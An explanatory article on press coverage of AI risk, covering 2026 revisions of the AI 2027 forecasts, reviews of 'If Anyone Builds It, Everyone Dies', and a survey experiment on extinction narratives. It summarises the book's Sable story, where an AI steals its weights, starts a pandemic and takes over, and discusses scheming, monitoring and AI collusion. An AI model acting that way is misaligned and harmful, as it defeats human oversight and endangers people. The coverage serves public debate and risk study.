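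AI 2027 included numerical forecasts alongside its story, which it described as one of many possible futures. TechCentral.ie reported that the 2027 estimate was probabilistic. eWeek noted that 2027 had never been a certainty, although it called the year a "central estimate", which sounds more like a median than a mode.

The Guardian could easily have confused the mode with the median in good faith. Confusing Lifland's settings with Kokotajlo's view is harder to excuse, because the forecasters say the website clearly stated whose settings it was using. They have since changed the default settings to Kokotajlo's.

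### The forecasts since January 2026

The delay soon began to shrink. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July.

Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward in April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder", AI so useful for programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half closer, which would put Kokotajlo's around the middle of 2029. These changes reversed more than half of the delay the Guardian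 had reported less than three months earlier.

The main reason was faster progress in coding. METR, which evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had estimated before. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Its forecast dates were slightly earlier again.

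A much bigger change followed on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. That put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

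All six people who wrote the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Simple extrapolations of several trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and most of them left out further acceleration from automation.

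The authors also give estimates of 35% to 65% for the chance that AGI, their term for AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every task, will arrive before 2028. An author whose estimate is above 50% has a median before the end of 2027, so the reading of the title that was wrong in January 2026 is now right for at least one of them.

Others think they have moved too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Tadepalli, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), argues that METR's findings are evidence about the automation of AI research but not about what comes after it. Many people who expect a longer wait think AI will first need data from fields outside AI research, which could be slow to collect even if the research itself goes quickly.

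## How did the Guardian treat If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built one. Unlike *AI 2027*, the book gives no date for when that might happen. The Guardian's books coverage featured it three times in three months and praised it, while reviewers elsewhere ranged from frightened to contemptuous. Some of the best objections came from people who also worry about superintelligence.

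### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky once wanted to build a superintelligence himself. He founded an institute for that purpose in 2000 but soon became more concerned with the dangers, according to Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk. The institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky now wants to stop the AI race, but he helped start it by introducing two founders of DeepMind to their first major investor, according to Transformer's *Book Review*.

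The argument begins with how companies make AI. Kraus (2025) explains the process in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the American law and security site Lawfare. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, known as weights, and run an algorithm that adjusts them as it processes trillions of words, rather than writing the language model's behaviour line by line as they would with ordinary software. Months later the model works, but nobody can tell how it will behave by looking at 500 billion numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares say such systems are "grown, not crafted". They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

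*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. The chess program Stockfish protects its queen and lays traps because those moves win games. It behaves as if it wants to win, and the book means only this by "wanting", not that the program has feelings. Companies have good commercial reasons to build AI agents that pursue goals in this sense.

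Developers don't get to choose an AI's goals. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and a taste for sugar helped our ancestors find food. That taste stopped being a good guide once there were supermarkets, yet people still crave ice cream and have even invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, a company might train an AI to be helpful and get one that pursues a different goal that happened to coincide with helpfulness during training. The difference might show only when the AI had new options.

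A superintelligence with such goals could kill people without hating them, because it would want resources that they need, and the most efficient plan for most goals would not involve keeping them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would easily win a conflict, like a modern army facing cavalry from 1825. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, and an AI could copy itself in minutes and invent weapons that no human had thought of. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals its own weights, starts a pandemic, and eventually covers the Earth with power plants.

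*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that the whole world must stop developing more powerful AI. Under its proposed treaty, an international authority would monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024, whereas companies train their leading models on tens of thousands. Publishing research into more powerful AI techniques would be illegal, and governments would back the treaty by threatening to bomb data centres.

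### The Guardian's three pieces

Short quotations from the Guardian's articles have appeared elsewhere. They give the general verdict, but any reservations the reviewers had may be missing.

On 6 September, ten days before publication, the Guardian listed the book among the biggest of the autumn, alongside a new Thomas Pynchon novel and Margaret Atwood's memoir. On 22 September the paper made it Book of the Day. David Shariatmadari, the paper's nonfiction books editor, praised its clarity and urged people who care about the future to read it, though he found its conclusions "hard to swallow". On 3 December Anjana Ahuja included it in the best science and nature books of 2025, calling it "surprisingly readable and chillingly plausible".

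This strong praise did not amount to agreement, since someone can find a conclusion hard to swallow and still reject it, or find a disaster plausible but unlikely. The headline on Shariatmadari's review was also more cautious than the book. It referred to how AI "could" kill us all, while the book's American subtitle uses "would".

The Guardian also told its readers that superintelligent AI was dangerous but that people could still act to avert disaster. This represents Yudkowsky and Soares fairly, since their title is a conditional and they wrote the book to persuade people not to build superintelligence.

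### Reviews elsewhere

The Times was at least as alarmed, with the headline "AI — it's going to kill us all". Its science editor, Tom Whipple, found the book's astonishing claims credible. He hoped they were wrong but could see no way to avoid the outcome the book predicts.

At New Scientist, Jacob Aron thought the book "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed". Zvi Mowshowitz, who admires the book, complained in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* that Aron never identified the flaw and only disputed what it means for an AI to want something. Adam Becker was harsher in The Atlantic. He accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere, but called the book "tendentious and rambling" and said they had failed to make a scientific case based on evidence.

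The most hostile British review was *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), in the New Statesman. Watkins described Yudkowsky's schooling, his Harry Potter fan fiction, his admirers in Silicon Valley and the death of his younger brother in 2004, and concluded that Yudkowsky was really writing about his own fear of death. Even if true, this has no bearing on whether engineers can control a superintelligence, and Watkins admitted he could not tell whether AI would one day kill us all. He also accused the book of "sanding off" Yudkowsky's opinions to suit airport bookshops. That is hard to reconcile with the book's proposal to bomb data centres, which, according to Transformer, it presents in the most shocking way possible.

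Ian Leslie reviewed the book for The Observer on 28 September. He found it "a lot of fun" but doubted that superintelligence was imminent, or that it would probably destroy humanity if it came. The Observer had been the Guardian's sister paper from 1993 until Tortoise Media took ownership of it on 22 April 2025. Some ties remained, as Tobitt (2024) reported for Press Gazette in *Tortoise-Observer deal signed and Lucy Rock named print editor*. The Scott Trust, which owns Guardian Media Group, took a 9% stake in Tortoise and a seat on its board, and the Guardian's company agreed to sell it printing and distribution services for five years. But Tortoise's founder, James Harding, was now The Observer's editor-in-chief, so Leslie's doubts are not evidence of the Guardian's view.

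The reviewers did not divide along political lines. The New Statesman, which leans left like the Guardian, was scathing about the book. On the right, Paul Wood called it important in The Spectator, while a reviewer for The Spectator Australia thought its argument urgent but poorly developed.

### One chance to get it right

Collier says that she too worries about superintelligent AI. Her main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a "fast takeoff", in which AI suddenly jumps from below human ability to above it on most intellectual tasks, but give the idea only two sentences in their introduction. They say that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Collier replies that if AI improves gradually, researchers will get more than one, because they can learn from each generation's failures.

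Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees and adds that even today's continuous progress is fast enough that there is effectively only one try.

However smoothly AI improves, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody can safely test it. But if that system closely resembles the one before it, lessons from the earlier one will probably still apply. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on those lessons to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth, but as Kraus points out, they don't make clear why the last safe AI and the first dangerous one should be so different.

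Yudkowsky has already been wrong about the pace of progress once. He predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years in that range.

Kraus thought Sable's world was unrealistic. When the story begins, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He seems to have been right about the testing, since companies and governments now test advanced models, although AISI has found that people are becoming less able to monitor them.

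Collier also argues that the book uses evidence selectively. It devotes a chapter to how companies grow AI, and presents this as a reason to expect strange goals. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. Reaching the same conclusion about two very different technologies isn't necessarily a mistake, but it means the facts about training can't be what first persuaded him.

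Collier argues that those facts may even count against him, because today's models learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking. One of the book's examples of alien behaviour is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier finds jealousy very human, and notes that developers have since made such open hostility very rare. But she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the fixes that worked on Sydney might fail on far more capable systems.

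### Whether the AI would win

Kraus doubts that evolution is a good guide to AI training, because developers can pause to test a model and change course, while no engineer supervised evolution. He puts most hope in using AI to help with alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a middle stage in which AI is capable enough to produce useful ideas and safe enough to work with.

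He also argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security could stop an AI from stealing its own weights or getting into a biology laboratory, and cheaper models could monitor it for scheming. Other AI systems might oppose it too. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AIs would more likely collude with each other and leave humans out.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in The Times Literary Supplement that a story like Sable's is very unlikely because it requires many improbable events. If an AI's plan had five steps, each with a 50% chance of working, the plan would succeed only about 3% of the time. Mowshowitz replied that Sable prepares backups and tries several routes at once. If it had four independent attempts at every step, each step would work about 94% of the time, and the plan about 72% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because one failure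 could alert people and spoil the rest. The strength of Marcus's objection therefore depends on how quickly people would notice and respond.

Transformer asked why humans keep monkeys around if powerful minds eliminate whatever is in their way. A reader replied in the comments that human activity endangers more than half of primate species.

None of these objections shows that building a superintelligence would be safe, and the critics don't claim otherwise. Kraus thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. But the objections do undermine the authors' confidence. Yudkowsky told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, and nothing in the published argument supports a figure that precise.

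The objections also affect which policies make sense. Limiting people to eight chips makes sense if a single AI could improve its own code until it hardly needed more hardware. If progress is slower and depends on large data centres, governments could use less drastic measures. Collier says mainstream safety organisations regard the book's demands as impossible to carry out and ruinous for the economy.

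### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Aron ended his New Scientist review by saying that effort would be better spent on "problems of science fact", such as climate change. Others have long argued that it would be better spent on AI's present harms. In 2023 a Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, dismissed stories about existential risk as fearmongering and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". If these critics are right, the Guardian did its readers a disservice by recommending the book so warmly.

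*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that style differences would not affect the results.

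Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised concern about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's views of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

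| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

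If the headlines had distracted people, the changes would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only the first is clearly more than chance. The P values are adjusted because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. Researchers usually treat a P value below 0.05 as significant.

The exception is the May result for impact, which just missed that threshold. It did not reappear in the larger June sample. But only the May experiment had British participants, so a small effect on British readers remains possible.

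In every group in the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction stories do not systematically distract the public, and their results support this for people who have just read a few headlines. They did not test the effect of months of such coverage, or whether editors and ministers, who have limited space and time, drop other subjects to make room for it.
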